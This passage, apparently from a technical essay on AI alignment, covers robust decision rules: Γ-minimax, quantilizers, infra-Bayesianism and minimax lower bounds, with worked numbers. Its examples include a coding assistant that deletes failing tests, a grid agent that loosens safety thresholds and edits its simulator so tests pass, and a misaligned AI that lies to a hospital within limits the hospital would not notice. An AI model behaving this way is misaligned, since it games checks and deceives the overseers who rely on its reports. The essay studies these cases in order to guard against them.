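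Lim proves exactly when this problem is absent, for classes in which all priors predict the same data. Two possible truths belong to the same group if the data can't distinguish them. Averaging the updated sets over the possible data gives back the original class if and only if all priors in the class agree on each group's probability and the distribution inside each group can vary independently of the other groups. Lim calls this *partially identified ambiguity* and argues that people should use the conditional rule only when it holds. The government's class doesn't qualify, because its zero average ties the size of a harmful effect to the size of a helpful one. An ε-contamination class qualifies if the contamination changes only the distributions inside the groups, not the groups' probabilities.

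The class of priors in the act-or-hold example fails too. The reviewer's approval rate would be 59.1 per cent under one prior and 57.1 per cent under another, so the reviews are some evidence about which prior is right. By Lim's standard, the designer should keep the ex ante plan.

The two rules can disagree even when a class passes Lim's test, as the class that Aradillas Fernández and colleagues use does. Suppose a policy's effect in a study population is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the effect at home can differ from it by up to 2. The conditional regret rule adopts the policy with probability 0.75 after a positive estimate and 0.25 after a negative one. If the estimate has a standard error of 1, one ex ante rule uses 0.87 and 0.13 instead. It can follow the estimate more closely because the estimate has the wrong sign 16 per cent of the time, and this noise supplies some of the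 randomness that the rule requires. With a standard error of 2, the noise is large enough that the ex ante rule always adopts the policy after a positive estimate and never after a negative one. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues prove that, if randomizing is allowed, the two rules agree only when knowing the effect in the study population would settle which choice is better at home.

Lim and Park ask whether a reasonable person would stick to a minimax plan after seeing the data. The plan's action is a Bayes action for the updated least favorable prior, so one can check whether that prior is still believable. In an example they take from Jörg Stoye, 1,000 patients receive an old treatment and 550 recover, while 100 receive a new one and 99 recover. Under the minimax regret rule, each treatment's score is its number of recoveries minus half its number of patients. The old treatment scores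 50 and the new one 49, so the plan is to use the old treatment.

To justify this choice, one would have to believe that the recovery rates differ by about 2.3 percentage points. Lim and Park prove that the rates differ by this amount under every least favorable prior for the problem. The trial found a difference of 44 points, with a standard error of about 2.

The example is extreme because the rule is meant for trials that assign patients by coin flips, which would almost never produce such a lopsided split. But Lim and Park found milder cases in an experiment that told some Saudi men how many other men support women working outside the home. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who received the information signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 1 of the 16 who did not receive it. The minimax regret rule would still withhold the information. Lim and Park found 18 subgroups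 in which the rule withheld it although a significance test at the 10 per cent level supported giving it. They searched many overlapping subgroups, so some of those test results may be due to chance.

They propose criteria that avoid such reversals by construction. The designer states a distribution $\mu$ over the data and, for each possible observation $x$, the set $Q_x$ of distributions to use after seeing it. With $u$ for the reward, the rule solves

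$$\max_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\min_{\pi\in Q_x} \mathbb{E}_{r\sim\pi}\big[u(\delta(x),r)\big]\Big].$$

The sets don't have to come from Bayes' theorem. For example, $Q_x$ could contain every distribution over a confidence interval. Lim and Park prove, for finite problems, that a person's preferences take this form if and only if the person maximizes expected utility when only the data matter, compares actions after one observation without considering what a plan would do after others, and takes the worst case over a set of distributions once the data are in. A parallel theorem covers regret.

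In the review example, with the updated priors as $Q_x$, the regret version of the criterion yields the conditional rule. The designer then never wants to change course, but gets no benefit from the review. A designer who can commit to a plan, for example by building it into the software, can achieve the lower ex ante regret instead.

### Quantilizers

Some alignment proposals have the same mathematical form as Γ-minimax. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed *quantilizers* for cases where the proxy reward leaves out something that people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

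A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $P$ over actions, such as the changes that human programmers make. It ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction $q$ of the base distribution, and draws one of these at random in proportion to $P$. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. So if each action $a$ has a hidden cost $c(a)\ge 0$, and $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution, then

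$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}[c(a)] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}[c(a)].$$

In an earlier example, 2 per cent of a coding assistant's attempts deleted the failing test, and these attempts had the highest proxy reward. A maximizer that could choose any attempt would always delete the test. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ deletes it 20 per cent of the time, which is the most the bound allows.

To see the connection with Γ-minimax, suppose the designer knows only that the average hidden cost under the base distribution is at most $C$. The class then contains every prior over cost functions that respects this limit, so it is a moment class. Against any policy $Q$, Nature does the most damage by putting the whole cost on the action whose probability has risen most. The worst average cost is therefore

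$$C\,\max_a \frac{Q(a)}{P(a)}.$$

A designer who wants to maximize proxy reward minus this cost should use a quantilizer, which caps the ratio at some value $1/q$ and, within that cap, shifts as much probability as possible to the actions with the highest proxy reward.

The designer can also use the formula to choose $q$. Suppose proxy rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 10 under the base distribution. The top fraction $q$ then has an average proxy reward of $10-5q$, and the designer can guarantee $10-5q-C/q$. If $C$ is 0.2, the best choice is $q=0.2$, which guarantees 8 points, compared with 4.8 for imitating the base distribution. A quantilizer with $q=0.02$ guarantees only −0.1.

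*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is probably safe, even if we can't vouch for any particular apple. But the paper leaves open how to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. In the numerical example, a designer who believes $C$ is 0.2 when it is really 0.8 gets a guarantee of 5 points instead of 8. Random samples may not correct the mistake, since a rare disaster can account for most of the average cost.

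The guarantee also weakens over a sequence of decisions. If an assistant quantilizes each of 10 steps separately with $q=0.2$, some sequences can become $5^{10}$, or almost 10 million, times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this but is harder to compute. The bound also requires hidden costs to be nonnegative. Otherwise, the average cost could be low only because the hidden benefits of some actions offset enormous harms from others.

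The base distribution has to be reasonably safe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives the example of a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution over the available outcomes. A uniform distribution doesn't reflect which outcomes people consider safe, so limiting how far the policy moves from it offers little protection. Programmers' past changes make a better base, but if only one in a million of those changes would solve a hard problem, a quantilizer that solves it reliably needs a $q$ of about one in a million. The bound then allows an expected cost about a million times that of the base distribution.

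### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's alignment research, applies a similar rule to uncertainty about the environment. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, called a *credal set*, and an agent judges each policy by its worst expected payoff over the set.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains why one might want this. Bayesian learning has good guarantees when the prior gives the true environment some probability. But the real world is too complex for any agent to include an exact description of it among its hypotheses, particularly if the world contains the agent itself.

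A bad set of hypotheses can keep an agent from ever learning. Suppose it assumes a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, but the flips actually come in runs of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of a long run of heads, about two thirds of all flips have been heads. The agent therefore gives heads a probability of about two thirds just before an even longer run of tails, and it makes the same kind of mistake at the end of every run.

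An opponent can exploit such an agent. Suppose Omega, a very good predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance that the answer is yes. Omega asks Bob one of them, and Bob may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice of question has nothing to do with whether his answer would be right, so he expects to gain 5 cents and bets. But Omega knows what Bob would answer to each question and asks one he would get wrong if there is one. Bob therefore wins only when he would be right about both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, and he loses 47.5 cents per round on average.

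Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set containing many distributions over how Omega chooses. In some of them the choice depends on the answers, and for any bet she might make, one of these gives her an expected loss. She therefore declines to bet and loses nothing.

A Bayesian who suspected Omega could also refuse. Bob gets into trouble because he is certain that the choice of question is unrelated to his mistakes. Ingrid's method protects her without a model of Omega, but it also makes her refuse when the question is random, giving up 5 cents a round. Similarly, in the act-or-hold example, the Γ-minimax rule forgoes an average reward of 0.45 if the 5 per cent estimate is right.

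A reader of the post questioned whether a learner always needs an exact model of a complex process, since it can sometimes tell two hypotheses apart with one well-chosen question, even if it can't compute what either predicts in general. Another reader replied that such cases are rare outside contrived examples. That seems right about the physical world as a whole, though a narrow task may still be simple enough for an ordinary prior.

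### Compromises between the average and the worst case

Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a compromise in 1952 for people who have a prior but don't fully trust it. Their *restricted Bayes rule* has the lowest Bayes risk under that prior among all rules whose worst-case risk stays within a chosen limit. In the act-or-hold example, the average regret under the 5 per cent prior is $0.95-0.45a$ if the assistant acts with probability $a$. With a worst-case regret limit of 2, the assistant would act 20 per cent of the time, and with a limit of 5, half the time.

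This approach is closely related to ε-contamination. If the contaminant can be any distribution, the largest Bayes risk over the class is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r(\pi_0,\delta) + \varepsilon\,\max_r R(r,\delta),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base prior. The Γ-minimax rule therefore puts a price on worst-case risk, while the restricted Bayes rule puts a limit on it. In the example, every limit between 0.91 and 10 corresponds to the same price, the ε of 0.043 at which the choice flips. A designer who finds it hard to say how much of the prior is in doubt may find it easier to say how large a loss would be acceptable.

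Another compromise, proposed by Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, is to score each action by a weighted sum of its worst case (with weight $\alpha$) and its best case (with weight $1 - \alpha$). If any prior is possible, acting has a best case of 1 and a worst case of −10, so the designer acts only if $\alpha$ is below 9.1 per cent. If ε is 0.1, the average reward from acting lies between −0.595 and 0.505, and the designer acts only if $\alpha$ is below 46 per cent.

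In *Friend or Foe*, Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang calculate this sum for a hospital that knows what share of patients need a risky treatment but not which ones. The hospital gains 1 point for treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 point for treating one who doesn't, and gets 0 for not treating. It gives the AI an attribute of the patients, such as their diet, and the AI reports how that attribute relates to the need for treatment. A misaligned AI can lie, but its report has to match the overall share of patients who need treatment, because the hospital would notice a mismatch.

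Suppose 30 per cent of patients need the treatment. If the attribute singles out 10 per cent of patients, the AI can get at most that many treated correctly if it is aligned, or wrongly if it is misaligned. Enlarging the group, up to 30 per cent, raises the possible benefit and the possible harm by the same amount. The hospital should therefore share an attribute that singles out 30 per cent if $\alpha$ is below one half, and share nothing if it is above.

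If 40 per cent of patients need the treatment, a misaligned AI has more room to lie. Given an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, it can report that two thirds of the larger group need treatment when nobody in that group does. That claim matches the known total, so the hospital treats the whole of the larger group unnecessarily. A cautious hospital can prevent this lie by choosing an attribute that singles out just under 20 per cent of patients.

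| Attribute singles out | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

Fudenberg and Liang prove that a hospital with several groups of patients should restrict information one group at a time as it becomes more suspicious. It should start with groups in which the share needing treatment is closer to one third or two thirds, and end with the most evenly divided groups. If it becomes more suspicious still after restricting all of these, it should cut the AI off from every group at once.

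If $\alpha$ is the probability of misalignment, the criterion is an ordinary average over two kinds of AI. But both cases are extreme. The worst case assumes that the AI knows exactly who needs treatment and wants the opposite of what the hospital wants, and that the attribute gives it the greatest possible scope for harm. An AI with merely imperfect goals would usually do less damage. The best case assumes that the attribute identifies the right patients perfectly. A hospital that doubts both extremes would need probabilities for the cases in between.

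## The prior inside every worst-case bound

Worst-case lower bounds don't assume a prior, but most are proved by choosing one and calculating the Bayes risk under it. In many problems, the minimax risk equals the Bayes risk under the least favorable prior. A designer who treats such a bound as a forecast of average losses has in effect adopted the prior used in the proof.

### The minimax theorem

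The lower bound for the coding assistant came from averaging its two risks with equal weights. Any other prior $\pi$ also gives a lower bound on the minimax risk:

$$\min_\delta \sum_r \pi(r)\,R(r,\delta) \;\le\; \min_\delta \max_r R(r,\delta).$$

This inequality needs no special conditions. The *minimax theorem* adds that the best bound of this kind is exact:

$$\max_\pi \min_\delta \sum_r \pi(r)\,R(r,\delta) \;=\; \min_\delta \max_r R(r,\delta).$$

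Like a saddle point, the equality is guaranteed when the problem is finite and the designer may randomize. In the coding example, any share of tidy-up users between 36.8 and 63.2 per cent gives a Bayes risk equal to the minimax risk of 2, so every prior in that range is least favorable.

To see why randomizing matters, suppose the assistant sees no remark and can only patch or rewrite. Either choice has a regret of 10 for one kind of user, so without randomizing the minimax risk is 10. But no prior gives a Bayes risk above 5, because the assistant can always pick the response that suits the more common kind of user. A proof that averages over a prior therefore can't give a lower bound above 5. If the assistant may choose by flipping a coin, its worst-case risk falls to 5, the same as the largest Bayes risk.

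A prior can give a lower bound close to the best possible even though its Bayes rule performs badly in the worst case. If 49 per cent of users want tidying, the Bayes risk in this smaller problem is 4.9, close to the maximum of 5. The Bayes rule is always to patch, which has a worst-case risk of 10. Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, warn economists about this, because a common numerical method is to find an approximately least favorable prior and report its Bayes rule. They found that this can fail in a treatment-choice problem, and give an algorithm that searches directly for an approximately minimax rule.

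Even where no least favorable prior exists, a sequence of priors can still give the exact bound. Kandasamy, in *Lower Bounds*, a set of lecture slides, considers the mean of a normal distribution with known variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ observations has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$ whatever the mean is. Under a normal prior with variance $\tau^2$, the Bayes risk is

$$\frac{1}{1/\tau^2 + n/\sigma^2},$$

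which approaches $\sigma^2/n$ as the prior spreads out but never reaches it. The average is therefore minimax, although no prior of this kind attains the bound. With 100 observations and $\sigma=1$, the minimax risk is 0.01. Someone whose prior has a standard deviation of 0.1 can expect half that error.

The equality also extends to restricted classes of distributions. *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) applies the game against Nature to forecasting. The forecaster announces a probability for each outcome and receives a penalty of $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability given to the outcome that occurs. If the class is closed and contains all mixtures of its members, then under very general conditions the forecast with the lowest worst-case average penalty is the member of the class with the highest *entropy*,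 which is the average penalty from forecasting with the true distribution.

If the forecaster knows nothing about which of eight reward functions is true, the best worst-case forecast gives each a probability of 1/8, and the loss is 3 bits whichever is true. If the forecaster knows only that at most 20 per cent of users want tidying, the best worst-case forecast is exactly 20 per cent, and the average loss is at most 0.72 bits. So a forecaster who wants protection against every distribution in the class has to forecast one particular distribution from it.

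### Yao's principle

Computer scientists use the same argument to show that every algorithm must be slow, or often wrong, on some input. In 1977 Andrew Yao applied the minimax theorem to randomized algorithms, which let chance decide some of their steps. A randomized algorithm $A$ amounts to a random choice among deterministic algorithms $a$. If $c(a,x)$ is the cost of running $a$ on the input $x$, then for any random input $X$,

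$$\max_x \mathbb{E}[c(A,x)] \;\ge\; \min_a \mathbb{E}[c(a,X)].$$

Lecture notes from Georgia Tech state the inequality in this form for finite sets of algorithms and inputs. A theorist only has to find one distribution of inputs on which every deterministic algorithm does badly on average, and the inequality then implies that every randomized algorithm does at least as badly on some input.

Suppose an auditor has time to open 500 of a program's 1,000 files and must say whether one of them hides a trap. Suppose also that half of all programs are clean and the other half contain one trap in a random file. If an auditor who finds nothing declares the program clean, they will be wrong about half of the trapped programs, or 25 per cent of all programs. If they declare it trapped instead, they will be wrong about every clean program, or 50 per cent of the total. Every method of auditing, randomized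 or not, therefore has an average error rate of at least 25 per cent across these programs, and so an error rate at least that high on some program.

The distribution with the highest error rate puts a trap in two programs out of three. If the auditor finds nothing, either verdict is then wrong for a third of all programs. An auditor can keep the worst-case error rate to a third by opening a random half of the files and, after finding nothing, declaring a trap one time in three. But if only one program in 1,000 contains a trap, an auditor who declares a program clean after finding nothing misjudges one program in 2,000.

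*Minimax Principle*, a set of University of Waterloo course notes, uses a similar distribution for networks. The algorithm receives either a network with links only between two groups of members, or the same network with one random link added inside a group. The notes call the inequality above the easy direction of Yao's principle. Under the full principle, some distribution makes it an equality, so the method can in theory always find the best possible bound. The full principle fails in some models of computation, but lower bounds need only the easy direction.

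Whether a distribution is hard also depends on how accurate the algorithm has to be. Suppose a yes-or-no problem is trivial for one input in ten and very hard for the rest. An algorithm that solves the trivial inputs and guesses the others is right 55 per cent of the time using almost no resources, even if being right 90 per cent of the time takes a great deal. *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* (Ben-David and Blais, 2020) proves that, in several standard models of computation, every function with yes-or-no answers and finitely many inputs (and at least one of each answer) has a single distribution that is hard at every level of accuracy. If being right at least two thirds of the time on every input takes an amount $C$ of resources, then being right with probability $(1+\gamma)/2$ on that distribution takes at least on the order of $\gamma^2 C$. Without such a result, a bound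 proved for one level of accuracy may be of little use at another.

### Le Cam, Fano and Assouad

Statisticians prove most minimax lower bounds by one of three methods, each of which starts by choosing a few hard cases and putting a prior on them. *Two New Families of Local Asymptotically Minimax Lower Bounds in Parameter Estimation* (2024) cites an argument that the vast majority of existing techniques bound a Bayes risk in this way.

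Lucien Le Cam's *two-point method*, from 1973, uses two possible truths that call for different actions. The theorist gives them even odds and asks how often the data would mislead the best possible test. The answer depends on the *total variation distance* $\mathrm{TV}$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two truths give to the same event. If every action costs at least $s$ under one truth or the other, then

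$$\min_\delta \max_r R(r,\delta) \;\ge\; \frac{s}{2}\,\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)\big),$$

where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the distributions of the data under the two truths. (*High-probability minimax lower bounds* (2024) gives the version for estimation, where $s$ depends on the distance between two parameter values.) If the coding assistant can only patch or rewrite after reading the user's remark, $s$ is 10 and the total variation distance is 0.6, which gives the minimax risk of 2 again.

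*Fano's method* uses many truths instead of two. The theorist gives $N$ reward functions equal probability and measures how much information $I$ the data carry about which is true. With $I$ in bits, any method of identifying the true function has an error rate of at least

$$1-\frac{I+1}{\log_2 N}.$$

If there are 1,024 reward functions and the data carry 3 bits of information about which one is correct, the error rate is at least 60 per cent for some function. The calculation behind this bound treats the functions as equally probable. If a designer instead has good reason to give one function a probability of 90 per cent, guessing that function without any data is wrong only 10 per cent of the time.

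*On Bayes risk lower bounds* (Chen, Guntuboyina and Zhang, 2014) extends Fano's inequality to any prior. The extended version includes $R_0$, the error rate the designer could achieve with no data, which is 10 per cent in this example. The Bayes risk cannot exceed $R_0$, however uninformative the data are.

Patrice Assouad's method, from about a decade after Le Cam's, treats the unknown as a list of yes-or-no questions and gives each answer even odds, independently of the others. The theorist applies the two-point method to each question and adds up the losses. Suppose a user has 20 preferences about code, and the assistant gets one remark about each, right 80 per cent of the time. If the preferences are independent, the assistant gets at least four wrong on average. But if one underlying taste determines all 20, the assistant can go by the majority of the remarks and averages only about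 0.03 mistakes. The bound of four is correct for the worst case, but it comes from a prior under which learning one preference reveals nothing about the others. Nayebi's communication bound relies on unrelated objectives in the same way.

*Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) derives Le Cam's, Assouad's, and Fano's methods from a single theorem, which also covers learners that choose what data to collect. The paper describes a general form of the two-point method that compares two mixtures of truths rather than two single ones. Le Cam's basic method and Assouad's are special cases of this form, but Fano's classical method is not, because it measures the difference between distributions with the KL divergence instead of the total variation distance.

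A bound for one prior usually doesn't apply to another. Chen and colleagues point out that the priors in minimax proofs are typically concentrated on a few specially chosen points. In their example of sparse linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a small number of the available variables, the parameters that attain the usual worst-case bounds have zero probability under any continuous prior. A researcher with a continuous prior would therefore need a separate calculation. Chen and colleagues provide one for a natural prior and find that, for one setting of its variance, the Bayes bound matches the minimax bound. With that variance, the worst case is also typical under a prior that someone might use. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information* (2023) adapts Fano's and Assouad's methods in another way, taking the learner's own prior into account when choosing the hard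 cases.

### Estimating a proportion

The classical example of a minimax rule with a hidden prior is the estimate of a proportion. Suppose a company surveys $n$ users to find out what share $\mu$ of them want tidying, and $X$ say that they do. The obvious estimate is the plain proportion $X/n$. Its expected squared error is $\mu(1-\mu)/n$, which is largest when users are evenly divided. The minimax estimate is instead

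$$\frac{X+\sqrt n/2}{n+\sqrt n}.$$

This is the Bayes estimate for the prior Beta$(\sqrt n/2,\sqrt n/2)$. A Beta$(a,b)$ prior has the same effect on the estimate as adding $a$ imaginary users who said yes and $b$ who said no. With 100 real users, the prior is Beta(5,5), so if 10 of them want tidying, the minimax estimate is 15 out of 110, or 13.6 per cent.

This rule's expected squared error is $1/\big(4(\sqrt n+1)^2\big)$ for every $\mu$, so its worst-case risk equals its average risk under the Beta prior. The rule is Bayes for that prior, so every other rule has at least this average risk. A rule's worst-case risk is never below its average risk, so no other rule has a lower worst-case risk, and this rule is minimax. Grünwald and Dawid call a rule with constant risk an *equalizer rule*.

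For 100 users, the two estimates compare as follows. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error.

| True share who want tidying | Typical error, plain proportion | Typical error, minimax estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2 points | 4.5 points |
| 20% | 4.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 5.0 points | 4.5 points |

The plain proportion is more accurate whenever the true share is below about 29 per cent or above about 71 per cent. Between those values the minimax estimate is more accurate, by half a point in the middle, where its prior is concentrated. That prior, Beta(5,5), gives a 95 per cent probability to shares between 21 and 79 per cent.

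For 10,000 users, the prior becomes Beta(50,50), which puts 95 per cent of its probability between 40 and 60 per cent. Planning a larger survey should not make anyone more certain about what users want. The prior narrows because shares near one half are the hardest to estimate, and with more data it has to concentrate closer to one half to keep the expected error as high as possible. At this sample size, the plain proportion is more accurate than the minimax estimate for any share outside about 43 to 57 per cent, and the minimax estimate reduces the largest expected squared error by only 2 per cent.

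Kandasamy also uses this example to show that the minimax risk shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and so does the Bayes risk under any fixed Beta prior. For 100 users, the minimax risk is 0.0021 and the Bayes risk under a uniform prior is 0.0016. A designer with the prior Beta(2,38), who expects a share of around 5 per cent, has a Bayes risk of 0.00033, about a sixth of the minimax risk. When the data are informative about every possibility, a minimax bound therefore gives a fair idea of how error falls with more data, whichever prior holds, but the prior matters much more when the data are weak.

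### Two worlds and a hundred labels

Feedback on AI systems can be weak in this sense. Suppose a company asks people which of two actions they prefer in various contexts. In 95 per cent of contexts, the labels are fair coin flips. In the other 5 per cent, they depend on which of two worlds is real. Action 1 is better in world A, action 2 is better in world B, and each label favors the better action with probability 0.6. The company collects labels in 100 random contexts and then chooses an action for the informative contexts. A wrong choice incurs a loss of $\gamma$.

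The KL divergence between the two label distributions in an informative context is $0.2\ln 1.5$, or 0.081 nats. On average five of the 100 contexts are informative, which makes 0.405 nats in all. Under even odds, a standard inequality puts the error rate of any test at $\tfrac14 e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$ or more. The company's average loss is therefore at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-0.405} = 0.167\,\gamma,$$

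and every rule loses at least this much on average in one of the two worlds. The bound is somewhat loose, since even the best test is wrong about 33 per cent of the time.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, prints a bound of this form for reinforcement learning from human feedback:

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\exp\big(-n\alpha\,\kappa\big),\qquad \kappa = 4b\,\mathrm{artanh}(2b),$$

where $n$ is the number of queries, $\alpha$ the share of informative contexts and $b$ the distance of the label probabilities from one half (0.1 in the example). His proof gives the two worlds equal priors. His rule for the labels needs a small repair. He writes that a label favors the truly better action with probability $\tfrac12+b$ in one world and $\tfrac12-b$ in the other. Since the better action changes too, action 1 would get 60 per cent of the labels in both worlds, and no amount of data could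 tell them apart. Defining the labels by action, as in the example, avoids this.

Now suppose the company has good reason to give world B a probability of only 1 per cent. The same inequality then gives an average loss of at least $\tfrac{w}{2}e^{-\mathrm{KL}}\gamma$, where $w$ is the probability of the less likely world, here 0.01.

| Probability of world B | Lower bound on the average loss | Average loss if the company ignores the labels and picks action 1 |
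|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.167\gamma$ | $0.5\gamma$ |
| 1% | $0.0033\gamma$ | $0.01\gamma$ |

At 1 per cent, the lower bound is 50 times smaller than under even odds, and the company can keep its average loss to $0.01\gamma$ without reading any labels. It has little reason to read them, because overturning odds of 99 to 1 would take at least 12 more informative labels for action 2 than for action 1, and the company expects only about five informative labels in total.

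To keep the expected loss to $0.01\gamma$ in both worlds, the company would need far more data. Gaikwad also proves an upper bound for a learner that can recognize the informative contexts and follows the majority of their labels. For this example, his formula gives about 230 informative labels, which would take about 4,600 contexts on average to collect.

Nobody has to believe in the even odds to use the worst-case bound, since it also holds for a company that gives world B a probability of 1 per cent. This is a good defence of the bound if the company can't say how likely world B is. But if the company knows that the probability is 1 per cent, the bound of $0.167\gamma$ describes a loss that it will probably not face, because always picking action 1 loses $\gamma$ in world B and nothing in world A.

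The company may trust its 1 per cent only partly. If it applies ε-contamination with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the probability of world B can range from 0.9 to 10.9 per cent, and the lower bound on the average loss ranges from $0.003\gamma$ to $0.036\gamma$. No rule can keep its average loss below $0.036\gamma$ for every prior in this class. If the company ignores the labels and picks action 1, its average loss is at most $0.109\gamma$, which is still below the worst-case loss of any rule, which is at least $0.167\gamma$.

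## Which priors over reward functions can be defended

In the last example, the company could base its 1 per cent on what earlier users wanted. Nobody has comparable records for everything people value, or for the goals that training will give future systems. Theorists have instead used priors that treat outcomes as independent or interchangeable, or that favor reward functions with short descriptions.

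### Independent rewards

Marklund and colleagues use an independent prior to prove that a safe proxy reward can require an enormous amount of information. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. An outcome is the complete record of what the agent will observe, including requests, incoming data and test logs. Suppose the proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so the code still passes. The grid has fewer outages for now, but there is a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The operator could close this loophole after noticing it, but there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance.

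The theorem uses the same two baselines as the earlier robot example. The *contemporary value* $V_0$ is the average value of the best policy someone could pick without information. For the grid, it is the value of carrying on without the agent's help. The *primordial value* $\overline V$ is the average value when a capable agent maximizes the best reward function someone could pick without information. The standard deviation of the true reward the agent then gets is $\overline\sigma$. The threshold for catastrophe, $V^\dagger$, can lie anywhere from $\overline V+\overline\sigma/2$ to $V_0$.

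The *attainability* $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy could produce it, averaged over the possible environments. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they are also independent of what the agent can attain. If the system's average value is at least $V^\dagger$, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\overline V+\overline\sigma/2)\big),$$

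where $\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. For a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the divergence is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}=2.33\text{ bits}.$$

The bound then depends on how reliably the agent can bring about the most attainable outcome.

| Highest attainability of any outcome | Information the proxy must contain |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 23 bits |
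| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 bits |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits (290 kilobytes) |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits (290 megabytes) |

A person's choice between two responses conveys at most one bit, so at one in a million the designer would need at least 2.3 million choices, which is expensive but feasible. Lowering the baseline makes much less difference than lowering the attainability. At a baseline of one in a million, the divergence is still only 9 bits.

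The proof is easiest to follow when every outcome is either safe (reward 1) or unsafe (reward 0). Suppose that one outcome in 100 is safe. Sort the outcomes at random into a million groups, and let the environment make only one group attainable. The designer doesn't know which group that will be, so the proxy has to contain a recommendation for each. A recommendation made without information about the rewards is safe 1 per cent of the time, and raising this to 50 per cent takes at least 2.33 bits. Because rewards are independent, information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits in total. The designer can't reduce this total by making some recommendations more reliable than others, because the number of bits a recommendation needs rises ever faster as it becomes more reliable.

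Marklund and colleagues suggest that the true requirement for the grid agent is far higher, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and a plan for every contingency might need millions or billions of outcomes. But in their formula, the information needed to identify a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one outcome in 100 is safe, identifying a safe one takes 6.6 bits. It would take a terabyte only if about one outcome in $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ were safe.

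Ordinary policies can be safe in this model even when most outcomes are bad, because some policies may lead to good outcomes more often than others. An agent that maximizes a reward for outcomes alone ignores this. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating what people do.

### Grouping similar outcomes

If independence held exactly, a person's reactions to a thousand outcomes would not help predict their reaction to the next one. But reward models predict unseen human choices better than chance, so the prior is wrong about ordinary outcomes. It could still be roughly right about outcomes unlike any that people have judged.

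Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem to address it. They divide the outcomes into known cells and assume that the reward is constant within each cell and independent between cells. The bound has the same form but uses the highest probability with which a policy can reach any outcome in a cell. They argue that this barely helps the designer. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

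Everything then depends on how attainability varies within a cell. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes and each is attainable with probability one in a million. If they are attainable or not all together, the bound stays at 2.3 million bits. If their attainabilities are independent, the agent can reach the cell 63 per cent of the time, and the bound drops to 3.7 bits. A single cell that the agent can always reach, perhaps one where it leaves the code alone, would lower the bound to 2.33 bits. (A low bound doesn't prove that so little information would be enough.)

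The cells are probably not independent either, because the same few concerns, such as avoiding injury, affect how people judge many kinds of outcome. A designer could still give the independent prior some weight. Suppose that weight is 10 per cent and the proxy averages 0.01 under this prior, while the other 90 per cent goes to a prior with enough structure for the same proxy to average 0.8. The overall average is then 0.72, and it stays above the threshold of 0.5 until the independent prior's weight reaches 38 per cent. But a system can pass this test with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, because the definition of catastrophe uses an average.

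### Weaker optimization

The third theorem of Marklund and colleagues concerns agents that optimize less hard. Let $P_0$ be the uniform distribution over the best policies that someone could pick without information, and $\hat v(\pi)$ the average proxy reward of policy $\pi$. The weaker agent draws its policy from the distribution $P$ that maximizes

$$\lambda\sum_\pi P(\pi)\,\hat v(\pi)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

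A small $\lambda$ keeps it close to $P_0$. For any positive number of bits, there is a proxy containing at most that much information, and a $\lambda$ above zero, that together give an average value higher than $V_0$. The theorem requires only finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the policies in $P_0$ differ in true value.

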